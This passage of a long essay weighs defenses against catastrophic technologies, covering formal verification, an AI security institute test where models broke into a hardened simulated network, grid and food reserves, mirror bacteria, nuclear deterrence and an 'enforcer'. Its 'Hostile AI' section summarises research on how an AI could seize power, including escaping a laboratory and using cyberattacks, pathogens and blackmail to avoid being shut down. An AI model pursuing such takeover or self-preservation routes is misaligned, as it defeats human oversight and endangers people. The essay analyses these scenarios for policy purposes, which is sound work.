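Formal verification could end the race for some software by ruling out whole classes of flaws before anyone installs it. Programmers usually test software by running it on many inputs, but they can try only a tiny fraction of the possible ones. A function that takes two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs, and checking a billion per second would take around 10^22 years. A proof covers every input at once, just as a few lines of algebra show that (a + b)² equals a² + 2ab + b² for every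 a and b.

Verification requires a specification, which states precisely what the software must or must not do; a proof that the code satisfies it; and a proof checker, a small program that examines every step of the proof. Language models suit the task of writing the proofs because their mistakes do no harm. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that the checker rejects an invalid proof and makes the model try again. People therefore don't have to trust the AI that wrote the proof, which would be useful if that AI belonged to an enforcer.

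Until recently, formal verification was too slow for most software. The best-known example is seL4, an operating system kernel (the system's core). It has only about 10,000 lines of code, but verifying it took around 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reports that Claude, working with the verification company Theorem, proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, components shared by many programs.

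Comparing the two projects overstates what AI achieved, because they proved very different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. Claude's proofs show, for example, that test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a certain size. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* reports that these proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a library receives data, and apply only to programs that do one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor in a simplified model of Linux. Most servers and personal computers use other processors. Still, memory errors cause many of the worst security flaws, and Claude found several bugs that years of testing had missed.

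Later projects went further. Within days, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering everything a complete program does on x86, the type of processor in most servers. Google DeepMind then proved that the compiled encryption code of the messaging app Signal matches its specification. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*, AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof and flagged 1 per cent of the code for people to review. Because these proofs cover compiled code, the instructions a processor actually runs, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it.

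As proofs get easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the hard part. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, stress that a proof applies only to its own specification and model of the world. If the specification of a hospital's drug pump omits a maximum dose, a proof that the pump meets it won't prevent an overdose. Anthropic's test on old logic bugs gives some idea of how much the specification matters. When Claude Mythos 5 had only the code and tried to argue informally that the code was correct, it found 8 of the 21 bugs. When the researchers also told it which rule the code should follow, it found all 21.

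A proof about code also does not stop someone from stealing a password. Correct software still lets in anyone with the right credentials, and it still applies badly chosen settings.

An enforcer would not need to prove everything, though, if it could isolate the parts that matter. In August 2026, the company Proofcraft completed a proof that the seL4 kernel keeps programs on a common type of Arm processor from interfering with each other or reading each other's data without permission (Proofcraft, 2026). A hacked program can then do little to a critical one running beside it. The US military tried this kind of isolation on an unmanned helicopter in the 2010s. Professional hackers started with full control of the camera's software and could not reach the flight controls, which seL4 kept separate. However, today's AI models are a tougher test than those hackers were.

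### An AI attack on a hardened network

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026) provides the strongest evidence that attackers have the advantage. It comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run, GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12 and GPT-6 Astra in all 11. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

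GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). At that price, many targets that used to be safe become worth attacking. Suppose breaking into a small company brings in $1,000 on average. A criminal would expect to lose money by paying skilled people $10,000 to do it, but to make a profit by spending $168 on an AI model.

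The conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding. Some Windows protections were off because they didn't work well in the simulation. A setup error also let the models start with more access to internal systems than AISI intended, although they had no passwords. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore cautioned that the result doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization or evade a capable security team.

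Nobody knows how much difference active defenders would have made. They would have had hours to notice the attack, but the fastest run took only 5 hours and 18 minutes. An attack that short could begin and end overnight, when few water utilities have security staff on duty. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) puts the cost of the fastest run at about $50.

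Experts spent five months securing a small network, with nothing old in it and no real users, and still misconfigured a router. A proof that the router's software was correct might not have helped, because the mistake was in the settings. Real organizations have far more settings and far less time to check them. AI could check them continuously. An AI that can break into a network for $168 could also show the network's owner how to secure it, but the owner would have to use it before an attacker does.

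Defenders may not have much time. AISI expects that models with open weights, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards, might have similar abilities in 2027, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* (2026). The NCSC now advises organizations to install fixes within hours, but two-thirds of British businesses did not have a policy of installing them even within two weeks.

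### Replacing weak cryptography

Software can be insecure even when it has been proven to implement an encryption algorithm correctly, because the mathematics of the algorithm itself may be flawed. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* distinguishes these flaws from mistakes programmers make when implementing an algorithm, and reports that Claude can now find both.

A serious weakness in a widely used algorithm could start a long emergency, because cryptographers need years to design and examine a new one. But much of the older cryptography already has a replacement. Quantum computers might one day break these older algorithms, so the US standards agency began collecting proposals for "post-quantum" standards in 2016. It published the first three in 2024, when quantum computers were still far too small to do this. The new standards would also help if AI found a weakness in the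 older algorithms before then, provided the new ones didn't share it.

In 2022, the US government set 2035 as its target for completing most of the switch to quantum-resistant encryption. Small organizations with old equipment will probably be among the last to finish. Switching can't protect messages that someone has already recorded and might decrypt later, so some of the damage from a late switch is permanent.

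The new standards could have weaknesses too. In 2022, researchers broke one of the candidates, SIKE, in about an hour on an ordinary computer, after experts had reviewed it for years without breaking it. The standards agency has since chosen backup algorithms based on different mathematics, so that one discovery is less likely to break them all. An enforcer could extend this approach by keeping a tested alternative ready for anything whose failure would be catastrophic. Maintaining these alternatives costs money every year and usually looks wasteful.

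### Power, water and food

Since some attacks on software will succeed, the physical systems that people depend on have to survive them. *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* (2026), an article by Siemens Energy in POWER Magazine, warns that AI can exploit a flaw in 15 minutes while utilities take months to recover. Siemens Energy sells equipment to utilities, so it has an interest in alarming them, but recovery can take that long if an attack destroys large machines.

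The cheapest protection is often to separate the computers that open valves and switch power from the ones that handle email and billing. When criminals locked Colonial Pipeline's business computers in 2021, the company shut down its main fuel pipeline for several days, partly because it couldn't be sure the attack would stay out of the control systems. A clean separation would have made that decision easier. Separation doesn't give complete protection, since the attack on Iran's Natanz facility reached computers with no internet connection, and it makes remote maintenance harder. An enforcer that wanted to watch every power station for attacks would need some of the connections that separation removes, although equipment that only lets data out could reduce the risk.

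Manual controls are a fallback when computers fail. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Crews drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored power within about six hours. They could do this because the grid still had manual switches and workers who knew how to use them, and a more automated grid might have neither.

Restarting an entire grid is harder, because most power stations need electricity from outside to start up. The few plants that can start on their own have to bring up the others one at a time. The US government and utilities practice defending the grid on Plum Island, near New York, in an exercise that grew out of a 2018 military project on restoring power after a cyberattack. Homeland Security News Wire's *On Plum Island, DOE Trains Utilities, Protection Teams to Defend the Grid* describes specialists carrying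 out realistic attacks on systems that closely resemble the utilities' own.

Large transformers, which raise or lower the voltage on long-distance lines, are the hardest part of the power grid to replace. They can weigh hundreds of tons, manufacturers build most of them to order, and a new one can take years to arrive. In 2013, gunmen damaged 17 of them at a substation in California. The utility avoided a blackout by rerouting power, but repairs took nearly a month. If an attack damaged many substations at once, utilities might not be able to reroute power.

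Spare transformers would help a great deal. At $5 million each, 200 would cost $1 billion, less than a thousandth of the estimated cost of Golden Dome. The spares would have to fit in many different places, which custom-designed transformers don't. In 2012, the US government tested a more flexible design by trucking a set from St. Louis to Houston, where workers had it running in less than a week.

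Reserves of food and water protect people while engineers make repairs. One person needs about 50 liters of stored drinking water for two weeks. A person who eats 2,000 calories a day needs about 60 kilograms of grain for 100 days, which would cost $15 at a wholesale price of $250 a ton. Grain for everyone in the world would cost roughly $120 billion, not counting storage and transport. That much grain is about a sixth of a year's global harvest, so governments would have to build up the reserve over many years to avoid driving up prices and causing hunger.

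A food reserve helps whatever the cause of the shortage, including a pandemic. If CEPI reaches its goal of developing a new vaccine within 100 days, a 100-day supply of food would let many people stay at home until the first doses arrive.

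## Which threats leave no workable defense?

Food reserves, clean air and software fixes help when an attack does limited damage or spreads slowly enough for people to respond. Nielsen worries about something worse, a "recipe for ruin", though nobody knows of one today. This would be a simple, inexpensive set of instructions that a person or small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity.

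Whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on the order in which people invent things. Long-range nuclear missiles would have been much less dangerous if someone had built an effective shield before many countries had them. But Nielsen thinks some recipes may be "dominant", meaning extremely hard to defend against regardless of the environment or what other technology exists. He regards the cheap black hole as only a logical possibility but finds self-replicating gray goo plausible, because something similar has happened twice on Earth. Living things spread across a lifeless planet, and microbes later filled the air with oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life at the time.

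Those precedents show that tiny replicators can transform a planet, but not that they can do it faster than people could react. The oxygen took hundreds of millions of years to build up.

Nielsen expects that people will eventually discover recipes for ruin and that superintelligent AI will speed this up. He admits this is largely an intuition, which people trained in other fields may not share. The essay *Defensive technologies for a world with digital minds* takes the opposite view, that the world "just doesn't seem that vulnerable" and favors defense.

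A civilization could have a catastrophic weakness for thousands of years without noticing, though. In his notes on Bostrom's paper, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere, where fires don't normally burn, and with sand made of thinly coated magnesium grains. Its inhabitants would have no reason to think fire was possible until they had learned a lot of chemistry. After that, anyone who could make a little oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread from grain to grain and consumed everything in its path. The example doesn't show that Earth has a similar weakness.

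### What defense can do in each of Bostrom's cases

Defense helps most in the "easy nukes" case, where small groups can cause mass destruction, and even an imperfect defense can be valuable there. Bostrom assumes that each order of magnitude between a million deaths and everyone's is equally likely. That range covers about four orders of magnitude, so on his assumption a defense that reduced the damage from every attack by 90 per cent would remove about a quarter of the risk, and one that reduced it by 99 per cent would remove about half. Getting rid of 90 per cent of the attackers would help just as much, but nobody knows how to do that.

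Defense can do much less about "worse global warming", because the harm comes from billions of people going about their lives. Sea walls and air conditioning help with the warming people expect, but they couldn't save agriculture in Bostrom's much hotter world. He thinks half the world's population might do something ruinous to save 1 per cent of their income each, or even less. The best remedy may be an invention that makes the harmful act unprofitable, as cheap solar power can do to coal. An enforcer that had held back energy research might be left with only rationing. But it wouldn't need to watch everyone, since emissions take decades to build up and it doesn't matter if a few polluters escape.

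No defense would work against an experiment that destroys the planet. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and the first test, in 1945, proved them right. If they had been wrong, nobody could have done anything about it afterward.

An enforcer's only protection against a physics experiment that might cause a disaster would be to check the risk calculations and stop the experiment if they looked doubtful. Suppose physicists calculate a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but one such calculation in a thousand contains a serious mistake, and in those cases the real chance is 1 per cent. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the calculated figure. Having several independent teams redo the calculation would therefore reduce the risk much more than refining the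 original estimate. This kind of suppression is also fairly easy, as long as the experiment needs an enormous machine that few laboratories have.

### Nuclear weapons

No country can protect its cities from a large nuclear attack. A major power could overwhelm even Golden Dome, the planned US missile shield, and an attacker could avoid any such shield by hiding a bomb in a shipping container. Shelters and stored food would save lives, but models of a large nuclear war suggest that soot could reduce harvests for years, so a 100-day grain reserve would not be nearly enough.

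Governments have controlled nuclear weapons mainly through deterrence and the scarcity of fissile material, rather than through defenses. Fissile material is scarce because it is hard to produce, but the energy released in a nuclear explosion is inexpensive. Nielsen calculates that the electricity equivalent of a one-kiloton explosion would cost only about $50,000 at wholesale prices. A much easier way to make fissile material would therefore remove most of the protection.

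Deterrence works on states because their leaders usually want to survive. By the mid-1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union both had weapons that could survive a surprise attack, especially missiles on submarines, so neither could expect to win by striking first. Before then, according to Bostrom, American war plans had leaned much more toward striking first in a crisis.

This kind of stability depends on both sides remaining vulnerable, so a good defense can undermine it. Suppose two countries have 1,000 warheads each, and one builds a shield that stops 80 per cent of incoming warheads. If its rival attacks first, 200 get through. If the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 90 per cent of its rival's warheads, the rival has only 100 left to fire back, and 20 get through. The shield makes striking first more tempting, and it gives the rival a reason to attack before the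 shield is finished. Worries like these helped persuade the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defenses by treaty in 1972, though the United States withdrew in 2002.

It isn't clear how safe deterrence has been. Bostrom cites an estimate that the superpowers had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war, and President Kennedy put the odds of war in the Cuban missile crisis between one in three and one in two. Other scholars, including Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller, think the risk was always very low. Deterrence may also be weakening, because better sensors, drones and AI make hidden weapons easier to find.

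An enforcer with power over states could also dismantle the weapons and inspect every country to make sure nobody rebuilds them. Bostrom suggests that a global authority might keep its own arsenal in case someone did. This approach might be safer than relying on deterrence, but it would solve the problem by taking weapons away rather than by defending against them.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Nobody has made one yet, and Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned against doing so in *Confronting risks of mirror life*. The 38 authors included scientists who had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most of the group were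 skeptical of the danger at first.

They worry because immune systems recognize microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules. Ordinary bacteria regularly get through small breaks in the skin, gut and lungs, and the body usually clears them. It might fail to clear mirror bacteria, partly because its enzymes have trouble cutting up mirror proteins, a step that normally helps it produce antibodies. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many organisms that eat bacteria might be unable to eat them. Mirror bacteria would struggle to use many natural nutrients, but some nutrients have no handedness, and common bacteria such as *E. coli* can live on those alone. In the worst case, mirror bacteria would spread through soil and water around the world and kill a large share of plant and animal species, including people.

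Clean air and respirators would be little help against mirror bacteria, which could also enter the body through a scratch or a meal. Medicines might work better, since a mirror-image copy of an antibiotic should kill mirror bacteria just as the original kills ordinary ones. Scientists might also develop resistant crops, or mirror versions of the viruses that attack bacteria. But Adamala and colleagues expect that nobody could deploy these countermeasures throughout the natural world fast enough to keep up with the bacteria as they spread and evolved.

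The obstacle is therefore scale, and an enforcer with far more factories and laboratories than people have today might partly overcome it. It could perhaps keep people alive with mirror antibiotics and food from sealed greenhouses, but that would hardly be a successful defense if the forests and fisheries died.

Safeguards built into the bacteria are not a good answer either. Scientists could make them dependent on a nutrient found only in the laboratory, but the bacteria might evolve to survive without it, and someone could fairly easily engineer a version without the safeguard.

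Adamala and colleagues recommend banning research that aims to create mirror bacteria, and banning the making of a complete mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins. They would leave other research on mirror molecules alone, because such molecules could be used in longer-lasting drugs. Mirror bacteria offer few benefits, which makes them an unusually easy case for suppression. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) contrasts them with nuclear weapons, which already existed when scientists began to warn about them and gave their owners a military advantage.

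More than a hundred scientists discussed the danger of mirror life at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in summer 2025. David Relman, who co-wrote the original warning, later said that he and his co-authors had spent several years looking for a fatal flaw in their reasoning without finding one, according to CISAC's *Health Policy Forum*. Researchers, funders and policymakers also signed a statement against creating mirror life unless new research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. But some signatories warned in Think Global Health that scientists' self-restraint will not be enough, because it is hard to see what would stop a determined attacker once the technology exists.

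*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) proposes ways for the United States to keep anyone in the world from making mirror life. It treats countermeasures as a limited fallback. RAND's *Mirror Life* (2026), a page on the same project, puts it more bluntly: "The only reliable defense is prevention." *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) found that no government had yet set out a policy on mirror life. RBC-Ukraine has since reported that US government documents mention "mirror organisms" and that the White House may be preparing restrictions.

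The danger remains uncertain because nobody has observed a mirror organism. According to the news site KZ24, British scientific advisers have pointed out that reversed molecules might also make it harder for mirror bacteria to infect cells. In 2024, Adamala and colleagues thought mirror life was at least ten years away. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that AI and progress in synthetic biology are bringing it closer.

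### Hostile AI

A hostile AI could be harder to stop than a terrorist group because it might be as capable as the systems defending against it. Barten and Martin (2025), in *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, ask whether AI that obeys its owners could stop an equally powerful AI capable of taking over the world. They describe two kinds of attack. An AI might spend years making itself useful to companies and governments, then strike once it controlled enough factories and robots. Or it might escape from a laboratory and gamble on a quick assault with cyberattacks, known pathogens and blackmail, perhaps because it expected its developers to shut it down.

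In Barten and Martin's analysis, defenders have to obey the law. A hostile AI can break into data centers, steal money and pay people to work for it, but a security company's AI has few rights outside its clients' computers. A police AI cannot act until someone commits a crime, and it has no authority abroad. A military AI could act abroad, but it might start a war. Lawful defenders also have advantages, such as money, public trust and help from the authorities. Barten and Martin leave open which side would be stronger overall.

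This handicap would affect an enforcer less because its mandate would cover everywhere. But if an AI gained power entirely through legal persuasion and business deals, a mandate to stop a short list of catastrophic acts might never apply. The enforcer would need permission to stop AI systems that had done nothing illegal, which is a much broader power than stopping attacks.

Barten and Martin also propose a "single domain theorem", under which the whole defense fails if attackers can win in any one domain that is enough for a takeover. This is true almost by definition, but it shows a limit to layered defense. If an attacker must get past three independent layers that each stop 90 per cent of attempts, only one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. But if it tries six separate domains, with a 5 per cent chance of success in each, its chance of succeeding in at least one is about 26 per cent.

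Attacking through a single domain may not be enough for an AI to take control of the world. Barten and Martin rate biology as strongly favoring attackers and computer security as moderately favoring them, but they call these ratings speculative. Even if an AI crashed the power grid or caused a pandemic, it would not thereby control the world, since it would still need people or robots to keep its computers running.

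O'Keefe points out that a hostile AI could use a temporary lead to seize power permanently, before people had time to adapt. Seth Herd, commenting on Barten and Martin's analysis, expects defenses like these to help against AI of roughly human ability but to provide only months or years of protection against AI that invents and plans far better than people do. A superintelligent enforcer could hold out longer, but it would have to stay ahead of every rival. Neyman's night watchman avoids that race by blocking rivals.

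### Does an undefendable weapon require a monopoly?

Some people who worry about the spread of AI would put all of the most advanced AI under a single authority. They argue that such AI will make it easy to design weapons that nobody can defend against. They expect deterrence to fail once thousands of people have these weapons, because some of them will not mind dying. The only option left, they conclude, is to keep people from getting the weapons, which requires an authority that controls the most powerful AI and is much stronger than everyone else.

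Keeping a weapon from terrorists doesn't always require one state to have a monopoly on it. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and together they have kept fissile material away from terrorists. They could still destroy one another, but deterrence is at least possible when only states can make the weapon.

For mirror bacteria, trying to establish a monopoly might backfire. Kalra and colleagues want the United States to work openly with China and other scientific powers. The necessary materials and skills are too widespread for secrecy to work, and an approach limited to one group of allies could provoke the competition it was meant to prevent, according to Homeland Security News Wire's summary of their strategy. A country that thought its rivals were trying to control a technology would have more reason to develop it.

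The case for a monopoly is much stronger for AI that can design many different weapons. Governments could ban mirror genomes, but they could not ban each of a thousand weapons that nobody has thought of yet, so they would have to control the AI itself.

Even then, several developers could operate under common rules, but more developers mean more chances of failure. If each of ten has a 1 per cent chance per year of letting a catastrophic weapon out, the chance that at least one does is nearly 10 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for a single developer. If there is no defense against the weapon, the other nine could not repair the damage, so their presence would not make up for the extra risk.

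But this calculation counts only accidental failures. A monopolist might deliberately use its power against everyone else, and nobody could stop it. If the chance of that were more than about 9 per cent a year, the monopoly would be the more dangerous arrangement, even if abuse were no worse than an escaped weapon. Nobody can estimate either number with any confidence. The argument therefore shows that someone has to control access to a weapon that has no workable defense, but not that one authority has to own all advanced AI.

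### Impossible or undiscovered?

The case for suppression depends on there being no defense, and an enforcer might be wrong about that. Bostrom calls a world "permanently vulnerable" if no protective technology is possible and people keep the ability to cause the harm. He warns that destruction might have the advantage even at "technological maturity", when civilization is close to the greatest productivity and control over nature it could ever achieve. Nobody can observe that stage in advance, so calling a vulnerability permanent is a claim about every defense anyone might ever invent.

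Physics can occasionally show that a threat leaves no workable defense. Some physicists have considered whether an experiment could make empty space itself decay into a more stable state. The decay would spread at close to the speed of light, so no warning could arrive early enough for anyone to respond. No comparable proof exists for self-replicating machines or mirror bacteria. The arguments that nobody could stop them depend on cost, speed and scale, which can all change.

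The history of life also doesn't show whether a disastrous arrangement of molecules is possible. Nielsen points out that random processes have tried only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, while someone who understands the subject can search for the dangerous ones directly. For example, evolution works in small steps and cannot reverse all of an organism's molecules at once, so we can learn almost nothing about how dangerous mirror life would be from its absence in nature. For the same reason, the lack of a natural defense doesn't mean that nobody could design one.

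An enforcer could not let an attack happen to find out whether a defense works. People usually make technology safer by releasing an early version and correcting its faults, but *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* notes that this doesn't work when the first failure could be a catastrophe. An enforcer could still test parts of a defense. For example, scientists can study how immune cells respond to mirror proteins and develop ways to detect mirror bacteria without making the bacteria.

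An enforcer could also consider how hard people had searched for a defense or a flaw in the warning. The warning about mirror bacteria is more convincing because some of the scientists behind it had wanted to make them and spent years looking for a mistake in the argument. But they had limited time and the tools of the early 2020s. If an enforcer assigned thousands of AI researchers to find a defense and they failed, that would be much stronger evidence that no workable defense exists, though still not proof.

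Stagnation pressure would give the enforcer a reason to end that search early. A ban is easier to justify if no defense is possible, and outsiders could not easily check the enforcer's conclusion if it kept the details of the threat secret. The enforcer would need a ban at first whether a defense was impossible or just undiscovered, but an enforcer that had stopped looking would keep the ban in place long after someone could have found a defense.

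## Would building defenses spare civilization from being held back?

An enforcer with good defenses has less reason to worry about who can make a weapon. If clean air and vaccines would stop almost any engineered virus from spreading, it could let many more people study viruses, and stagnation pressure should ease. A simple formula shows by how much:

Expected disasters a year = n × a × (1 − p) × (1 − d)

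Here n is the number of people who have a dangerous capability, a is the share who try to misuse it in a given year, p is the share of attempts that the enforcer stops beforehand, and d is the share of the remaining attacks that defenses contain. The formula is only an illustration, since nobody knows these numbers for any real weapon.

Suppose that a is one in a million, matching Bostrom's guess about the apocalyptic residual, and that the enforcer stops nobody beforehand. The number of people who could have the capability then depends on the defenses and on how many disasters the enforcer will tolerate:

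| Attacks that defenses contain | People, if it tolerates one disaster in 100 years | People, if it tolerates one in 10,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 | 100 |
| 99 per cent | 1 million | 10,000 |
| 99.99 per cent | 100 million | 1 million |
| 99.9999 per cent | 10 billion | 100 million |

Ten billion is more than the world's population, so an enforcer in that position would not need to restrict anyone. But an average of one disaster every 100 years means about a 63 per cent chance of at least one in any century, which is a lot to tolerate when each disaster could devastate civilization.

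In the formula, policing and defense have the same effect. Stopping 99 per cent of attempts allows for a million people with the capability, as does containing 99 per cent of attacks, and doing both allows for 100 million. But in practice, policing has to expand as more people get the capability, while many defenses do not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, make a similar point about dangerous experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases reduces the risk by the same proportion however many experiments are under way, but every laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Similarly, a city's air filters cost the same whether 10,000 people or 10 million know how to make a virus.

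### Failures that happen together

An enforcer would probably have to combine several defenses to contain 99.99 per cent of attacks. Four defenses that each stop 90 per cent would be enough if they failed independently. But suppose one attack in 1,000 can defeat all four, perhaps by using a pathogen that doesn't spread through the air and that no laboratory is looking for. The defenses then contain only about 99.89 per cent of attacks, and the number of people who could have the capability falls from 100 million to about 9 million. Adding a fifth defense with the same weakness would raise that number only to 9.9 million.

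A shared weakness could also let many attacks through at once. Among 100 million people, about 100 would attempt an attack each year, and once one of them succeeded, others could copy the method. Civilization might not recover from dozens of such attacks, even if it could recover from one.

The formula is also too optimistic because attackers can choose how to attack. Suppose there are ten kinds of attack, and defenses contain 99.99 per cent of attacks of each of the first nine kinds but only 90 per cent of the tenth. If attackers pick at random, about a million people could have the capability. If they all pick the tenth kind, only 100,000 could, and improving the other nine defenses would not raise that number. If there were no workable defense against the tenth kind, the number would return to 10,000, unless the enforcer could restrict that kind of attack separately.

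Strong defenses might deter some people from attacking, which would lower a. But to have the same effect as raising d from 99 to 99.99 per cent, they would have to deter 99 of every 100 attackers.

### Gaps that research opens

New technology can open a defense gap by making a good defense useless. Suppose research opens four such gaps a year, and defenders take three months to close each one. On average, one gap is open at any time. Halving the pace of research would halve that average, and so would closing each gap in six weeks.

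An enforcer can slow research with an order, but closing gaps in the defenses faster takes laboratories, factories and people willing to install the defenses. So the enforcer might keep pausing research to let the defenses catch up. This would be a milder form of stagnation pressure, but if new gaps kept appearing, research could be paused much of the time.

Pauses don't automatically reduce the total danger, though. If research would eventually open 40 gaps and each stayed open for three months, the periods of exposure would add up to ten years, whether the gaps appeared over one decade or four. A pause helps only if defenders use it to prepare, so they can close the next gap faster or prevent it from opening.

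Defenses that cover a whole class of attacks, such as clean air and proofs that rule out memory errors, can spare civilization from being held back. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* expresses the hope that each dangerous technology will have at least one protective technology to match it. Cheap vaccines or genetically improved immune systems might replace surveillance as a defense against bioterrorism. Against "easy nukes", people might build explosion-resistant buildings or live so far apart that each bomb would kill few of them.

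Rebuilding the world's cities in this way would take decades, and the bombs might arrive first. If each danger needed its own antidote, the enforcer would also have to wait for a new one every time someone invented something dangerous. Broad defenses relieve stagnation pressure much better because they can be in place before anyone knows what the next weapon will be.

Research on defenses can itself create danger. Nielsen gives the example of mousepox, a relative of smallpox that infects mice. Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile for pest control accidentally made the virus far deadlier. Later work, some of it biodefense research into what terrorists might do, produced versions that killed even vaccinated mice. People worried that a similar change could make human smallpox as lethal. Nielsen also mentions brain-computer interfaces, which might help people resist a hostile superintelligence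 but could create new risks of misuse.

Under the formula, defensive research that halves the share of attacks that get through achieves nothing if it also doubles the number of people who can attack. An enforcer could keep the dangerous parts secret, but perhaps not for long. The mathematician John von Neumann argued in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them, and he expected any attempt to fail within a decade. Clancy (2023), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, replies that even a few years could be valuable now, if AI is about to transform what defenders can do.

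Defenses also need upkeep for as long as anyone can attack, and an enforcer can't make people forget what they know. Suppose the enforcer lets 100 million people have a capability because its defenses contain 99.99 per cent of attacks, but the defenses fail everywhere for one week a year. About two attacks a year would succeed, instead of one a century. An enforcer that foresaw such lapses would have a reason not to widen access. Passive defenses reduce this problem, since the filters in a million buildings are unlikely to all clog in the same week.

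### Setting an acceptable level of risk

Better defenses would not free anyone from restrictions if the enforcer's mandate were to make disasters as unlikely as possible. With 100 million capable people and defenses that contain 99.99 per cent of attacks, the formula gives one disaster a century. Reducing the number of capable people to 10,000 would lower that to one every million years. An enforcer that ignored what people lost through restrictions would have no reason to lift them, because they would still lower the risk.

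The economist Charles Jones studied how much risk is worth accepting for the sake of progress. In the "Russian roulette" model of Jones (2013), in *Life and Growth*, each generation decides whether to do research that will probably make it richer but might kill it. Research is approximately worthwhile if:

g > v × π / (1 − π)

Here g is the proportional rise in consumption if the research succeeds, π is the chance of disaster, and v is the value people place on being alive for a period, as a multiple of what they consume in it. If research would raise consumption by 2 per cent, people should accept a chance of disaster of up to about 0.4 per cent when v is 5, but only up to about 0.1 per cent when v is 20.

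Under common assumptions, v rises as people get richer, because an extra dollar matters less to them. A rich enough society therefore stops research entirely, even if the chance of disaster is tiny. An enforcer that gave no weight to consumption would act as if v were infinite and stop research immediately.

The outcome is less extreme in Jones's second model, where scientists can work on saving lives as well as on raising consumption. Growth in consumption might slow from 4 per cent to 1 per cent a year, for example, but it never stops. This suggests that an enforcer should move researchers into defensive work instead of closing their laboratories, although the model leaves out the possibility that their discoveries could help attackers.

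How much risk people should accept also depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. In a later paper on AI, Jones finds that under one standard assumption, large enough gains could justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, the acceptable risk in the same models is much lower. An enforcer that had to work out the acceptable risk for itself could therefore defend almost any policy.

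An explicit threshold would avoid this. Suppose the mandate required the enforcer to keep the risk below one disaster in 10,000 years. Once the risk was that low, the enforcer would have no reason to restrict anyone further, and better defenses would allow it to loosen the rules. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed something similar for AI companies. In its example, outside assessors would make sure no company caused more than a 1 per cent risk of existential catastrophe per month. That adds up to about 11 per cent over a year, so a threshold isn't necessarily strict.

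A very strict threshold could bring back most of the restrictions. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural disasters have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance per year of causing human extinction. If an enforcer allowed engineered disasters only that often, it could let just 11,500 people have a dangerous capability, even with defenses that contained 99.99 per cent of attacks.

A threshold also doesn't limit how long the enforcer can hold research back while it waits for the defenses to improve. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) considers a regulator of AI companies that also sets a deadline for each advance. In the paper's scenario, the final AI model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the threshold allows without safety research, so that research would have to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months with all of a company's computing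 power, for a total of at least 17 months. The deadline allows 30 months for the whole project, including building the model.

If safety research were half as productive, the work would take more than 34 months, and the company would have to break one of the two promises. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and Gan takes the scenario's figures from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The regulator therefore has to commit to a threshold and a deadline without knowing whether a company can meet both.

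Delay can set civilization back less than one might expect, because computing power keeps growing in the meantime. In Gan's scenario it quadruples every year. A company that spent the first year on safety could then build AI at the originally planned pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. One such plan leaves an 8 per cent risk of catastrophe, even if safety research is barely productive enough for the plan to work. Building at full speed leaves a 75 per cent risk, even with more productive research. Under the safer plan, customers lose 13 per cent of the value they would have received from the company's services over five years.

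An enforcer could make the same two promises about any dangerous technology, to limit the risk and to limit how long it would hold people back. It could be sure of keeping both only if it knew how fast defenses would improve. Somebody else would also have to check its risk estimates, since an enforcer that exaggerated the danger could stay within its risk limit and still ban almost anything.

### Can growth pay for safety?

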